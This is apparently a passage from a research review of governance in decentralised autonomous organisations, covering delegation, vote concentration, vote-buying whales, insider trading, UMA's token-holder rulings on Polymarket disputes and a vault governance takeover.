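Registration is meant to let a DAO keep its treasury and its employees' unearned tokens out of the vote, but the researchers found registered treasury tokens in one DAO and registered unearned tokens in five. Registration also keeps out most ordinary holders. Among the 36 DAOs that require it, only four had registered more than half of their eligible tokens, and three of those required no separate step from holders. Two of the three register everyone automatically, and the third, the insurance provider Nexus Mutual, checks people's identity before they can own tokens. The lending service Goldfinch lets anyone own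 tokens but checks identity before they can vote, and only 0.43% of its tokens were registered.

In 14 of the 36 DAOs, exchanges and lending services held more tokens than all registered voters did.

Staking rules have had a stranger effect. Fifteen of the DAOs require voters to lock up their tokens, so that nobody can buy a majority, vote and sell straight away. None of the DAOs with this rule had suffered such an attack. But in some of them, the lock must last up to four years for holders to get the most votes and the largest share of profits. Few investors want to wait that long, so firms have found a way around it:

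1. The investor gives tokens to an intermediary, which locks them for the longest period and keeps renewing the lock.
2. In return, the investor gets a substitute token that earns most of the profits and can be sold at any time.
3. The intermediary keeps the votes.

One such firm, Convex, had 53% of the votes in the trading service Curve and 46% in the digital currency project Frax. StakeDAO had 57% in Angle, and Aura had 65% in Balancer. The locking rule was designed to prevent anyone from buying a majority, but it helped to give three of these DAOs a majority voter. An intermediary may let its own token holders decide how it votes, so these blocks of votes don't necessarily reflect one person's judgement. The link between the rule and the concentration is still unusually clear, because the intermediaries exist to get around the lock.

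### Does delegation concentrate power or spread it?

Pahari and colleagues also blame delegation for concentrating votes. They compared the share of votes held by the ten largest voters with and without delegated votes. Delegation raised that share by more than five percentage points in a fifth of the DAOs, and by 19.5 points in Gitcoin, which funds open-source software. The only clear exception was the trading service 0x, which lets one wallet divide its votes among several delegates.

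This contradicts Austgen, Fábrega and colleagues (2023), who argue in *DAO Decentralization* that delegation usually makes a DAO less centralised. They count people who never vote as one enormous block, the "inactivity whale", rather than as thousands of separate small holders, because these people all behave in the same way. When some of them delegate, the block shrinks and control of their tokens passes to several different people.

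Their measure, *voting-bloc entropy*, first groups together everyone whose interests point the same way on a set of proposals. In the simplest version, it then takes the largest bloc's share of all tokens and calculates

$$-\log_2(\text{share of the largest bloc})$$

A bloc with 80% of the tokens gives 0.32, and one with 50% gives 1. Higher numbers mean less centralisation. Splitting tokens among several wallets doesn't change the result, because wallets with the same interests stay in the same bloc.

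The theorem on delegation follows almost immediately. When inactive holders delegate, only the delegates' blocs grow. If none of these blocs ends up larger than the inactive bloc was at the start, the largest bloc has not grown, so entropy has not fallen.

The five-voter example shows how both sides can be right by their own measures. Suppose inactive holders own 80 of the DAO's 100 tokens. Ana, Ben, Cleo, Dan and Eve own the other 20 in the same proportions as before, and each votes differently from the rest. The inactive holders then delegate 30 tokens, either all to Ana or six to each of the five voters.

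| | Nobody delegates | All 30 go to Ana | Each voter gets 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inactive share of all tokens | 80% | 50% | 50% |
| Voting-bloc entropy | 0.32 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Ana's share of active votes | 40% | 76% | 28% |
| HHI of active votes | 0.285 | 0.598 | 0.214 |
| Nakamoto coefficient of active votes | 2 | 1 | 2 |

Giving everything to Ana makes her the sole decision-maker, yet entropy rises exactly as much as when the votes are shared out. The inactive bloc is still the largest, so this version of the measure ignores what happens among the people who vote. (Austgen and colleagues add that entropy can't rise if one delegate ends up with at least as many tokens as the holders delegated. The middle column is a counterexample, since Ana ends up with 38. Entropy falls only if a delegate outgrows the bloc that was previously the largest.)

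Turnout in the median DAO is about 4% of tokens, so the inactive bloc is nearly always larger than any delegate's share. This makes the theorem's condition easy to meet, and meeting it is therefore weak evidence that a few people make the decisions. Unlike a real whale, an inactive bloc can't pass a proposal, and it can block one only by leaving the vote short of its quorum.

Still, inactivity gives large holders more power. *Voting-Bloc Entropy* (Fábrega, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by several of the same researchers, gives an example in which half of all tokens vote and, apart from the large holders, voters favour a proposal by two to one. Large holders with 12.6% of all tokens can then defeat it. They would need slightly more than 25% if every token voted, and about 1.1% at a turnout of 4.3%.

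Delegation can therefore protect a DAO from outsiders even while it concentrates power among its members. In the toy DAO, a stranger needs more than 20 tokens to outvote everyone else before the inactive holders delegate and more than 50 afterwards, even if Ana controls most of the opposing votes.

The accuracy of a decision depends on how the votes cast are distributed, so the comparison by Pahari and colleagues is more relevant. But it supports a weaker conclusion than the one they draw. Delegation changed the top ten's share by less than five percentage points in most of their DAOs, and the change was negligible in about 40% of those that allow delegation. The top ten's share is also a coarse measure. It would be 100% in every column of the table above, because the DAO in that table has only five active voters.

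Neither side has shown what the delegators would have done if they had not delegated. The DAO lost their judgement only if they would have voted independently. Most holders do not vote, but even if these delegators would not have voted either, the extra votes may still have given one delegate too much weight.

### Counting voters who act alike as one

Nobody can observe people's interests directly, so Fábrega and colleagues estimate them from voting histories. They take ten proposals at a time, use a standard algorithm to sort voters with similar records into three groups, and calculate the entropy of the groups' token holdings. The table shows four of the DAOs they measured. The last column gives the largest group's approximate share of the tokens, calculated from the average entropy.

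| DAO | Gini coefficient | Nakamoto coefficient | Average participation | Voting-bloc entropy | Largest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimism | 0.997 | 20 | 20.2% | 0.99 | 50% |
| Nouns | 0.779 | 35 | 3.0% | 0.88 | 54% |
| Uniswap | 0.999 | 28 | 9.6% | 0.74 | 60% |
| Aave | 0.995 | 9 | 0.7% | 0.54 | 69% |

A majority takes at least 28 Uniswap voters if each is counted separately, but a single group of people with similar voting records holds about 60% of the tokens. The measures also rank the DAOs differently. Optimism, a blockchain network, is second worst by the Gini coefficient and best by entropy. Fábrega and colleagues caution that their measure is better for following one DAO over time than for comparing DAOs. Their measure also depends on the choice to divide voters into three groups, since the largest of the three always has at least a third of the tokens.

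Uniswap votes on proposals twice, so comparing the two rounds provides a test of the measure. The first round, held informally on Snapshot, is meant to build agreement before the binding second round. Entropy fell from 0.78 in the first round to 0.66 in the second, which corresponds to a rise in the largest group's share from about 58% to 63%. Measures based on token holdings alone would have shown no change.

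The test confirms that the measure detects agreement, but agreement isn't always a sign of centralised power. Suppose a hundred engineers separately examine a code upgrade, and each judges such upgrades correctly 95% of the time. Any two of them will vote the same way on about 90% of upgrades, because both are usually right. Their votes are independent in the sense the jury theorems require, yet an algorithm that uses only voting records would put most of them in one bloc. Fábrega and colleagues suggest giving less weight to proposals that nearly everyone supports, such as security fixes. This helps, but it also discounts some of the proposals with the clearest right answers.

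To tell shared judgement from shared error, researchers would have to know which answer was correct and then check whether people tended to be wrong together. None of these studies includes that information.

### Why concentration alone can't show a bad decision

Madhwal and colleagues stress that their figures measure how many votes people could cast, not whether they act together. Two delegates who together hold 60% of the votes may vote against each other. One person may also own several wallets that researchers count separately, and a single wallet may belong to a student society whose members debate how to vote.

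Even if we knew exactly who controlled each vote, we could not tell from that alone whether the distribution leads to good decisions. The earlier example of five voters with 40, 30, 15, 10 and 5 votes illustrates this, assuming that they judge independently and that a coin toss settles ties. If their competences are 0.83, 0.77, 0.65, 0.60 and 0.55, in the same order, their votes are almost exactly proportional to the optimal weights. The group is then right with probability 0.855, compared with 0.816 if everyone had one vote. If all five instead have a competence of 0.65, the group is right with probability 0.726, compared with 0.765 if everyone had one vote.

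The two cases have the same Gini coefficient, HHI and Nakamoto coefficient. Yet unequal votes raise accuracy by four percentage points in the case where the people with the most tokens are also the best judges, and lower it by four in the other.

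## Observational studies: do large holders and delegates change outcomes

Researchers have studied whether large holders and delegates make decisions worse by looking for their effects in vote results, trading around votes and the later growth of the projects. A large vote does harm only if it changes a decision for the worse.

### How often one voter decides the result

Suppose the winning side has a share *w* of the votes cast, and the largest voter, who is on that side, has a share *s*. This voter could have changed the result by switching sides if *s* > *w* − ½, but by abstaining only if *s* > 2*w* − 1.

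*Centralized Governance in Decentralized Organizations* (Cong, Rabetti and colleagues, 2024) has the figures needed for a rough answer to whether large holders and delegates change outcomes. The study covers 2,988 proposals from 216 DAOs, using the quarter of each DAO's proposals that drew the most votes.

| | Winning share | Largest voter's share | Share needed to reverse the result by switching | Share needed to reverse it by staying away |
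|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 84.4% | 37.5% | 34.4% | 68.8% |
| Median | 99.1% | 31.2% | 49.1% | 98.2% |

The largest voter could have reversed the result by switching sides if we go by the averages, but not if we go by the medians. Settling this would take a calculation for each proposal, which Cong and colleagues don't report. But in half of the proposals the winner had at least 99.1% of the votes, so a single voter would have needed nearly half of all votes to reverse the result.

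Close votes are rare. Among proposals from a DAO's own managers, 97.5% passed, and only 7.9% ended with support between 40% and 60%. In a vote that close, a voter on the winning side with 31% could have reversed the result by switching sides or not voting. So one large holder probably decides the outcome of a small minority of proposals. Several acting together could decide far more, since voters with at least 5% each cast about three quarters of the votes on average.

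Lopsided results don't prove that large holders are unimportant, because their opposition may stop a proposal before it reaches a vote. Submitting a formal proposal to Uniswap takes 2.5 million tokens (Han, Lee and Li, *A Review of DAO Governance*, 2025). If the largest delegate objects during the forum discussion, the sponsor has little reason to go on. The voting record would then show no defeat or decisive vote, even though that delegate had settled the question.

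The arithmetic also holds everyone else's vote fixed. On most platforms people can watch the votes come in, so a large early vote may persuade others to follow it or not to vote. Some decisions are never put to token holders. For example, the company Uniswap Labs developed the third version of the Uniswap exchange, and the DAO neither proposed it nor voted on it.

### What delegates do with other people's votes

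Andrew Hall of Stanford University and Sho Miyazaki collected records from 18 Ethereum DAOs for 2021 to 2023, covering more than 250,000 voters and 1,700 proposals. Hall's summary for a16z crypto, *What happens when anyone can be your representative?*, reports that holders had delegated only about 17% of voting power. Delegations tended to concentrate on a few popular delegates, and the average delegate voted on 33% of proposals.

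A delegate who doesn't vote silences the people behind them as well. But the 33% counts every delegate equally, including those with a single small supporter. Delegates who voted more regularly tended to receive more votes, according to a16z crypto's *Liquid democracy in the wild*, so the share of delegated votes that delegates actually cast is probably higher than a third. Small holders were also more likely to delegate than large ones. (The publisher is an arm of Andreessen Horowitz, itself a large token holder.)

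It is harder to establish whether delegates vote as their supporters would wish. In the abstract of *Fairness in Token Delegation*, Messias and Ide report that delegations are often misaligned with the priorities holders express. They matched forum accounts to 391 blockchain addresses and used a language model to extract each person's interests from 15,259 posts. They then grouped people by their main concern, such as finance or how the DAO governs itself.

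The results don't support the abstract's claim very well. The paper gives no rate of mismatch and doesn't compare individual holders' interests with the votes of the delegates they chose. Its 391 addresses come from a website's list of delegates, so they are a poor sample of ordinary holders. Even a reliable mismatch rate wouldn't measure accuracy, since a delegate who knows more than their supporters might do better by disagreeing with them.

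Fan, Shu and Xie (2025) took a more favourable view of delegation in *Is There Wisdom Among the DAO Crowd*, finding that MakerDAO token holders gave more votes to delegates who acted in the holders' interest. According to their slides, *Is there wisdom among the DAO Crowd* (2025), a delegate whose share of "correct" votes, as the study classified them, was one standard deviation higher had a 4.5% higher probability of gaining delegated votes and earned $247 more a month. Delegates who owned more of MakerDAO's tokens voted correctly more often, and those who owned more of its competitors' tokens did so less often. This supports Strnad's worry about investors who hold rival projects, and suggests that a delegate's own stake is useful information for anyone choosing a delegate.

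### A whale that buys votes and then sells

A large holder may know that a proposal is bad for the DAO and still want it to pass. The economists Han, Lee and Li model such a holder in *Decentralized Autonomous Organization Governance*, published in *Management Science*.

1. A platform issues tokens. One whale receives some of them, and many small users buy the rest.
2. A proposal comes up that would make the platform less valuable to every token holder but pay the whale a private benefit. It might, for example, move treasury money into a business the whale owns.
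3. All the users vote against it. The whale can buy just enough tokens to reach a majority, but its purchases push up the price, and its trading costs grow with the square of the amount it buys.
4. After winning, the whale sells all its tokens over several periods, which pushes the price down.

The whale goes ahead only if the private benefit exceeds the fall in value of the tokens it started with plus the extra cost of trading. The table applies the model's formula to one of the paper's numerical settings, in which the tokens are worth 4 in total and the proposal destroys half of that value.

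| Whale's initial share | Loss on its initial tokens | Extra trading cost | Private benefit needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 1.81 | 1.81 |
| 20% | 0.40 | 0.81 | 1.21 |
| 40% | 0.80 | 0.21 | 1.01 |
| 60% | 1.20 | 0.08 | 1.28 |
| 80% | 1.60 | 0.14 | 1.74 |

The most dangerous whale here holds about 40% of the tokens. It can buy the remaining votes it needs cheaply, and other people bear most of the damage. It would destroy 2 units of value for any private benefit above 1.01 units. A whale with 80% would need a much larger private benefit, because it would bear most of the loss itself.

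If the whale had to keep its tokens locked for two periods after the vote, the benefit needed at 40% would rise from 1.01 to 1.46, because the whale would have less time to sell everything. Low turnout would reduce the benefit needed. In the model, a proposal needs half of all tokens to pass. If 5% were enough, a whale that already had 5% would need a benefit of only 0.10.

User numbers can amplify these effects. More users make the platform more valuable, so the whale has more to lose, and joining becomes safer for others. The same platform can therefore end up with many users and a well-behaved whale, or with few users and a dangerous one. A long enough token lock rules out the second outcome.

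This danger differs from Strnad's, in which the large holder wants the right answer but is sometimes mistaken. Han, Lee and Li's whale has no useful information, and the only proposal it can push through is harmful. The model therefore shows when a selfish whale would act, but not whether whales do more harm than good.

### Growth and concentration in 570 DAOs

To test the model, Han, Lee and Li downloaded the votes cast on Snapshot between July 2020 and September 2024. They kept the 570 DAOs that had at least ten proposals and a token with market data. For each DAO and week, they calculated the HHI of the votes cast and compared it with growth in the following week. They measured growth mainly by *total value locked*, the dollar value of the assets people have deposited with a platform. They adjusted for lasting differences between DAOs and for months that were good or bad for all of them.

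Growth was lower after weeks with more concentrated votes. Han, Lee and Li put the effect of a one-standard-deviation rise in the HHI at 3.9 percentage points of weekly growth, but this uses only part of their equation, which is

$$\text{growth} = -0.143\,\text{HHI} + 0.107\,\text{HHI}^2 + \dots$$

The second term offsets much of the first. For a DAO that starts at the average HHI of 0.32, a rise of one standard deviation, to about 0.60, lowers predicted weekly growth by 1.2 points. Above 0.67, predicted growth rises with concentration, as the model predicts for whales who would bear most of the damage themselves. Growth in the number of users follows the same pattern.

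Even 1.2 points a week, if it lasted a year, would leave the platform with little more than half the deposits it would otherwise have had. An effect that large makes it more likely that something else drove both growth and concentration.

One candidate is waning interest. The HHI here is calculated from the votes people cast, so it rises when small voters leave. Suppose a DAO has one holder with 300 votes and 700 people with one vote each. If everyone votes, the HHI is 0.09. If 600 of the small voters lose interest and stop voting, it rises to 0.56, although the large holder has bought nothing. People who stop voting may well be withdrawing their deposits too. A struggling project's token also gets cheaper, which makes it easier for someone to buy a large share. In both cases decline causes concentration, and measuring concentration a week earlier doesn't solve the problem if the decline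 takes months.

Han, Lee and Li tried to avoid this problem by using airdrops, in which a project gives away tokens to users. They found 138 DAOs that had held one, and the HHI was 0.07 lower afterwards. They then replaced each DAO's actual HHI with the value predicted from the airdrop, the platform's size and its token price. The coefficients kept their signs, but the turning point moved from 0.67 to 0.17. If the predicted values have about the same average as the real ones, more concentration would go with *faster* growth in a typical DAO. Airdrops are also a doubtful natural experiment, because projects choose when to hold them and free tokens attract users regardless of their effect on voting.

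The negative link also comes from a minority of the data. In 79% of the observations that Han, Lee and Li used for their test of illiquidity, the top three voters cast at least half of the votes. Concentration had no significant relationship with growth in deposits in those observations, and the relationship was clearly negative only in the other 21%. This fits the idea that a whale is most dangerous when it is close to control, but it provides no evidence that further concentration does harm in DAOs that a few voters already control.

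### What softens the effect

Han, Lee and Li report three factors associated with a weaker link or with faster growth, all consistent with the model.

- *Size.* Concentration had a less negative relationship with growth on platforms with more deposits or more users, where a whale's own tokens are worth more.
- *Illiquid tokens.* A token is illiquid if modest trades move its price a lot, which makes votes expensive to buy and sell. Where the top three voters had less than half of the votes, a one-standard-deviation rise in illiquidity went with weekly growth 2.4 points higher. Where they had half or more, it made no clear difference.
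- *Long-term incentives.* DAOs that required voters to stake or lock their tokens grew 5.6 to 7.2 points faster a week than those that didn't, and 8.4 to 9.0 points faster than a matched group of similar DAOs.

The staking result is too large to take at face value. A platform that grew 5.6 percentage points faster every week for a year would end up about 17 times as large as it otherwise would have. Staking can also raise the total value locked directly, since staked tokens may count towards it. User numbers aren't inflated in this way, and they still grew 3.5 to 5.7 percentage points faster. But projects may introduce staking when they expect to grow, and matching them by region, type and size doesn't account for those expectations.

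Locks can also help create a whale, a drawback that the model leaves out. This happened when Convex gained a majority in Curve.

### Trading before proposals

The model's whale buys tokens before a vote, and Cong and colleagues looked for such purchases on the blockchain. In the month before someone formally created a proposal, total trading in the DAO's token was 16.8% above its earlier level. Trading rose by 52.5% among the tenth of voters with the most votes and by 17.9% among the tenth with the fewest. It rose by 59.2% among *proposal managers*, who run a DAO's page on Snapshot and probably belong to its core team, though that estimate is much less certain.

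The two groups seem to have traded for different reasons. Top voters leaned more towards buying before a proposal than after it, whether the token's price then rose or fell, and made no unusual short-term profit. Cong and colleagues infer that these voters were buying tokens to gain votes. The timing is consistent with this, because Snapshot typically counts the tokens a person holds when the proposal is created, so someone can buy beforehand, sell the next day and still vote.

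Managers leaned towards buying only before proposals that the market welcomed. Their market-adjusted returns over 15 days were 9.5 percentage points higher on trades made in the month before a proposal than on trades made afterwards. Cong and colleagues call this insider trading. The advantage was 15.8 points in DAOs without a discussion forum and 3.6 points in those with one. It was about 16 points in the quarter of DAOs with the most unequal votes and roughly zero in the quarter with the least unequal votes.

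Managers might simply have wanted more votes on proposals they liked, so Cong and colleagues also looked at tokens that carry no votes. People who lend money through Compound receive such tokens, whose value depends partly on the DAO's decisions. About six days before the forum discussion of a proposal began, Compound's voters made roughly 6.5 times as many transactions in the affected tokens as usual. Wanting more votes can't explain that increase, but Cong and colleagues had no prices for these tokens, so they couldn't tell whether the trades made money.

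Insider trading takes money from the people on the other side of the trade, but it doesn't show that the DAO made the wrong decision. Managers profited from proposals that raised the token's price. Cong and colleagues also didn't show that the votes top voters bought changed any result.

Their evidence of harm to whole projects comes from two market crashes in 2022, the fall of the Terra-Luna currencies in May and the collapse of the exchange FTX in November. They compared the 25% of DAOs with the most abnormal trading before proposals to the 25% with the least. Deposits in the high-trading group fell by about 17% more after the Terra-Luna crash and about 36% more after the FTX collapse. But they grouped the DAOs by trading, not by how concentrated their votes were. Speculative projects may also have heavier trading, and they would suffer more in a crash however they were governed.

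### When growth can stand in for a right decision

None of these studies measures whether a vote picked the correct option. Treating slow growth or a falling price as a sign of bad decisions assumes that the correct option is the one that makes the project more valuable, and that deposits, user numbers or the token price reflect this value soon enough to measure. The first assumption is Strnad's definition of the right answer for an economic DAO, but the second goes beyond that definition and often fails.

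A good decision can look like a mistake in weekly data. Suppose a lending DAO votes to stop accepting a risky asset as security for loans. Deposits fall the next week because the asset's owners leave, but a year later the asset collapses and the DAO survives because of that vote. Some proposals also spend or move the deposits themselves, which is one reason Han, Lee and Li count users as well. Growth also reflects advertising, competitors and the price of Bitcoin, none of which the voters chose.

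The first half of the assumption also fails for a DAO that funds public goods, because a grant can be what the members wanted and still lower the token's price.

### Evidence that concentration does no harm, or helps

Madhwal and colleagues found no clear relationship between the concentration of delegated votes and the market value of 28 DAOs' tokens. The rank correlation was −0.12, compared with 0.61 between value and the number of token holders. In a larger set of 44 DAOs, valued over their whole trading lives, those with more concentrated delegated votes tended to be worth less, but this difference almost vanished once the researchers accounted for the number of delegates.

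In Han, Lee and Li's model, a dangerous whale lowers a platform's value partly by keeping people away. If this happens in practice, comparing only DAOs with equal numbers of delegates hides some of the harm. The sample of 28 DAOs is also too small to settle the question, since the test would reliably detect only correlations of about 0.5 or stronger.

Madhwal and colleagues found slightly higher average monthly returns in the more concentrated of 43 DAOs, but the difference could easily be chance. This is weak evidence that concentration is harmless. Investors who know that a whale dominates a DAO will pay less for its tokens from the start, so later returns can be normal even if the whale does harm. The study also measured concentration in October 2026 but returns from 2021 onwards, so some whales may have arrived after the returns they are supposed to explain.

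Madhwal and colleagues found that tokens did about 1.7% worse against Bitcoin over the 11 days around the end of voting than at other times, but the result was no longer statistically clear once they removed overlapping periods. Cong and colleagues found an average market-adjusted gain of 4.0% in the week around a proposal's creation. Neither result separates the votes that a large holder decided from the rest, so these price movements don't settle whether large holders change outcomes either.

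The strongest case for large holders comes from research on companies. Economists since Shleifer and Vishny (1986) have stressed that large shareholders correct managers' failures, as Han, Lee and Li note. Easily traded shares can help, because they let an investor build a stake large enough to make this oversight worthwhile. Han, Lee and Li argue that the opposite is true in DAOs, because there are no managers to watch and easy trading mainly helps whales buy votes.

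Their own review weakens that argument, because many DAOs depend on a company, a foundation or a paid development team. Somebody has to check what Uniswap Labs builds and what a foundation spends, and small holders have little reason to do it. A whale might protect small holders from the developers but also be able to exploit those holders itself. A regression of growth on concentration measures only the net effect, so a weak result could mean that whales do little protecting or exploiting, or that they do a lot of both and the effects offset each other.

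## Case reports: token votes on matters of fact, and bought majorities

Some token holders vote on questions whose answers other people can check, so it is possible to tell whether a vote picked the right option, which growth figures can't show. The best example is UMA, a blockchain project whose token holders rule on disputed bets from Polymarket, a prediction market where people trade shares in the outcomes of elections, wars and football matches. A Yes share pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't. When people can't agree on whether it happened, UMA's token holders decide, which makes them more like a token-weighted jury than like DAO members voting on a budget.

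### How UMA settles a bet

Kota (2026), in *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, and Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle Is Not Enough*, describe the process:

1. Someone proposes an answer and puts up a bond, which is money they risk losing if the answer is wrong.
2. Anyone can dispute the answer during a set period of between two hours and two days. If nobody does, the answer stands and the winners collect their money.
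3. A disputed answer can go to UMA's token holders, who have as many votes as the tokens they have staked. They first submit sealed votes and later reveal them. This takes two to four days.
4. The winning answer is final. Voters who chose a different answer lose part of their stake, and so do those who missed the vote.

People dispute only about 1.5% of proposed answers, according to Kota.

### Why voters try to guess the majority

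UMA has no independent way to check which answer is correct, so it counts the winning answer as correct, and its penalty for wrong votes falls on voters in the minority.

| | Majority picks the right answer | Majority picks the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Voter picks the right answer | No penalty | Penalty |
| Voter picks the wrong answer | Penalty | No penalty |

Suppose a voter is 80% sure that the right answer is No, but thinks there is a 70% chance that Yes will win. Voting No carries a 70% risk of the penalty, and voting Yes a 30% risk. A voter who cares only about avoiding the penalty will vote Yes.

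Most of the time this probably favours the truth. Strangers who want to vote alike need something to agree on, and when the evidence is public, the true answer is the obvious choice. But a wrong answer is just as safe to vote for if everyone expects it to win. Sealed votes stop people from copying votes already cast, but voters can still argue about the case beforehand or say how they plan to vote.

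A large holder can make a wrong answer look like the likely winner. Suppose one holder has 25% of the votes and everyone knows they favour the wrong answer. If the other votes come from many independent people who are each right 90% of the time, those people easily overrule the holder. But if people with about 26% of those other votes side with the holder to avoid the penalty, the wrong answer wins.

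The penalty for missing a vote adds to the problem. The swing voter's curse implies that a voter who knows nothing about a question should usually abstain, but at UMA abstaining costs money. The easiest way to avoid both penalties is to find out what others will do and copy them. The penalties also give people a reason to vote and study the evidence, and small holders in most DAOs lack such a reason. But Liu and colleagues point out that the expected reward may be too small to justify the effort of checking a difficult case.

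Voters may also have bets of their own, and Liu and colleagues describe how someone could profit from this. Once it is clear that an event hasn't happened, its Yes shares may cost only a cent or two. Someone who buys 500,000 of them at two cents pays $10,000 and collects $500,000 if UMA's voters can be persuaded or outvoted. If the manipulation succeeds, the people who voted honestly pay the penalty instead of the manipulator.

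UMA relies partly on the fact that a corrupt ruling would lower the value of its token. This deters large holders more than small ones, since a holder with 5 million tokens loses $500,000 if the price falls by ten cents. But Liu and colleagues note that the loss has no fixed relation to what a manipulator could gain from a particular bet, and that it doesn't compensate the people who lost money. They propose letting anyone appeal to a trusted reviewer, who could confiscate the stakes behind a wrong ruling. To deter a manipulator who could gain $500,000 and needed half of the votes, voters would have to stake at least $1 million in total.

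### The Ukraine minerals ruling

Liu and colleagues' main example of a wrong ruling is a March 2025 Polymarket bet on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the United States before April. No qualifying agreement existed, but someone proposed Yes before the deadline. Someone else disputed it, and UMA's voters confirmed Yes. Trading volume was about $7 million, which counts every trade and so exceeds the amount that finally changed hands.

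Jakobson, in *Polymarket's $7M Ukraine Mineral Deal Debacle Traced to Oracle Whale*, blamed a large UMA holder. Critics reported that this holder had cast about 5 million tokens, roughly a quarter of all votes, through three accounts. That share alone doesn't show that the holder decided the ruling. If the holder had 25% of the votes and cast them for Yes, the winning side, switching to No would have reversed the result only if Yes received less than 75%. Abstaining would have reversed it only if Yes received less than 62.5%.

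Others denied that anyone had attacked the vote. They said the large holders who vote in most disputes had backed the answer they expected to win, to collect their rewards and avoid the penalty. Polymarket acknowledged that the ruling went against its users' expectations and its own clarification of the rules, but it refused refunds because it didn't consider this a market failure.

The two explanations call for different remedies. If a bettor used a large block of tokens to win a bet, UMA needs a stronger deterrent against manipulation. If the large holders had not bet on the outcome and just followed one another, the existing penalty may have contributed to the mistake. The size of the holder's vote fits both explanations, so telling them apart would require knowing whether the people behind the accounts also owned Yes shares.

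### Errors of fact and disputes about wording

In many disputes, people agree about what happened but not about what the bet meant. One of the best known concerned whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, would wear a suit in public before July 2025. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026) reports that traders bought and sold more than $200 million of shares on the question. Zelenskyy attended a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers. Some people called this a suit, while others said it lacked features such as a tie or a matching set. UMA's voters ruled No. Traders complained that a few people controlled the vote and had interpreted the rules to their own advantage, but UMA's co-founder, Hart Lambur, rejected claims of manipulation.

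Rahman, Al-Chami and Clark (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of decentralised prediction markets, list this among several kinds of badly defined bets. They describe the trousers as matching the jacket, so researchers who have studied the case disagree about the clothes. The table combines some of the survey's examples with the minerals case and a dispute from June 2026.

| Bet | What people disagreed about |
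|---|---|
| Ukraine agrees to a minerals deal before April 2025 | Whether a qualifying agreement existed, although public evidence showed that it didn't |
| Zelenskyy wears a suit | What counts as a suit |
| Zelenskyy is *Time*'s Person of the Year for 2022 | Whether he wins if the magazine names him together with "the spirit of Ukraine" |
| A US strike destroys Iran's Fordow nuclear site | The damage itself, since the two countries gave different accounts and no neutral party could visit |
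| Who wins Venezuela's presidential election | Whether to accept the government's result or the contrary findings of election monitors and foreign media |
| The US and Iran make a permanent peace | Whether an interim agreement counts as permanent |

The Iran bet was much larger than the one on minerals. Dina (2026), in *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree*, reported that the two countries had announced an interim agreement to reopen the Strait of Hormuz, while the contract required a permanent end to hostilities. The dispute was still open on 15 June 2026. Nine holders had half of UMA's voting power, so if they agreed on what "permanent" meant, the other holders could not have outvoted them. UMA's votes were still less concentrated than in the median DAO measured by Madhwal and colleagues, where two delegates had more than half.

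Jury theorems need a correct answer that exists before the vote, and the minerals bet came close to having one. In the suit case, the rules may not have settled the question. If they didn't, the vote itself created the answer, and a voter's competence has no clear meaning. Voters in such a case also have the most reason to guess how the majority will vote, because the evidence gives them little to go on.

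Clearer contracts can prevent some of these disputes. Rahman and colleagues mention a later bet on whether Donald Trump and Vladimir Putin would hug, whose rules included a whole paragraph defining a hug. Polymarket can also add clarifying notes while people are trading, but a note may change the bet for those who have already bought shares.

### How often UMA's voters are wrong

We can't tell from famous disputes how often UMA's voters make mistakes, because people remember the rulings that outraged somebody. To get a broader sample, Wen and colleagues searched Polymarket's records of 140,582 bets up to October 2025 and found 558 disputes, about 0.4% of the total. In 259 of these, the bet had reached a final result. They then asked five language models, all since superseded, to settle each bet by searching the web for evidence from before the ruling.

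The models agreed with the official result in 71% to 90% of cases. DeepSeek V3.1 had the highest rate, agreeing in 232 cases and disagreeing in 27.

This measures agreement, not accuracy. Either the model or UMA could be wrong in each of the 27 disagreements, and both could be wrong in the other 232 cases, perhaps because they relied on the same misleading news story. The study therefore puts no limit on how often UMA errs. A model might also have agreed with UMA because it found or remembered a report of the final result. The only safeguard against this was the researchers' instruction to ignore later evidence.

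Some of the 259 results may not have come from a token vote. Wen and colleagues give a typical history as "proposed, disputed, proposed, resolved". If nobody disputes the second proposal, the bet can end without a token vote.

Many disputes are also easy. Liu and colleagues found that more than half of the challenges they examined concerned answers proposed too early. A voter needs only the contract's dates to see this, so UMA's voters and a language model could agree on most disputes without either being good at hard ones. The minerals ruling is more worrying because the premature answer won even though this kind of error is easy to spot. In August 2025, UMA's token holders approved a change that lets only vetted addresses propose answers for Polymarket. That should reduce premature proposals, but it doesn't change how the final vote works.

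Suppose people dispute 1.5% of answers and UMA's voters get one dispute in ten wrong. The voters' mistakes then affect about 0.15% of all answers. That may be a good record for a settlement system, but a jury should be judged on the cases that reach it, and an error rate of 10% on those may be poor. Undisputed answers don't test the voters, and some of those answers may be wrong too.

A panel of language models wouldn't remove the problem of correlated votes. Kota gave three models the same evidence on 1,189 bets from Kalshi, a prediction market whose own staff settle its bets. The correlation between any two models' errors ranged from 0.53 to 0.69, so the three were equivalent to only about 1.3 to 1.5 independent models. Their combined answer, weighted by confidence, was right 83.4% of the time, compared with 82.4% for the best model alone. When the models debated, accuracy fell to about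 76%, lower than any of them achieved alone, because confident wrong answers led other models to abandon correct ones.

### Buying a majority in order to steal

UMA's voters can be wrong about what happened or what a contract means. In a governance takeover, the attacker gathers votes to pass a proposal that hands over other people's money, rather than to answer a question. The attacker is the selfish whale of Han, Lee and Li's model, but may need very few tokens.

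Term Labs, which developed a lending service, also offered vaults: pooled deposits that outside managers invested. Each vault had its own DAO, through which depositors could veto the managers' changes. But depositors could vote only after exchanging their vault shares for voting tokens, and almost nobody did. Five veto votes between August 2025 and June 2026 drew no votes at all, according to Nexus Mutual's *Term Finance Governance Takeover*, an account by an insurer that sells cover against such attacks. It and BlockSec's *~$10.26M Lost* (2026) describe how an attacker took advantage of this in August 2026:

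1. On 17 August, the attacker put half an ether (Ethereum's currency) into one vault and exchanged the shares for 0.485 votes. The only other registered voter had 0.05, so the attacker now had 91% of the votes.
2. The attacker submitted a proposal to empty the vault, disguised as a routine veto. Its text urged depositors to vote yes in order to block a manager's change, although a yes vote actually supported the theft.
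3. The proposal stayed public for six days. Only the attacker voted.
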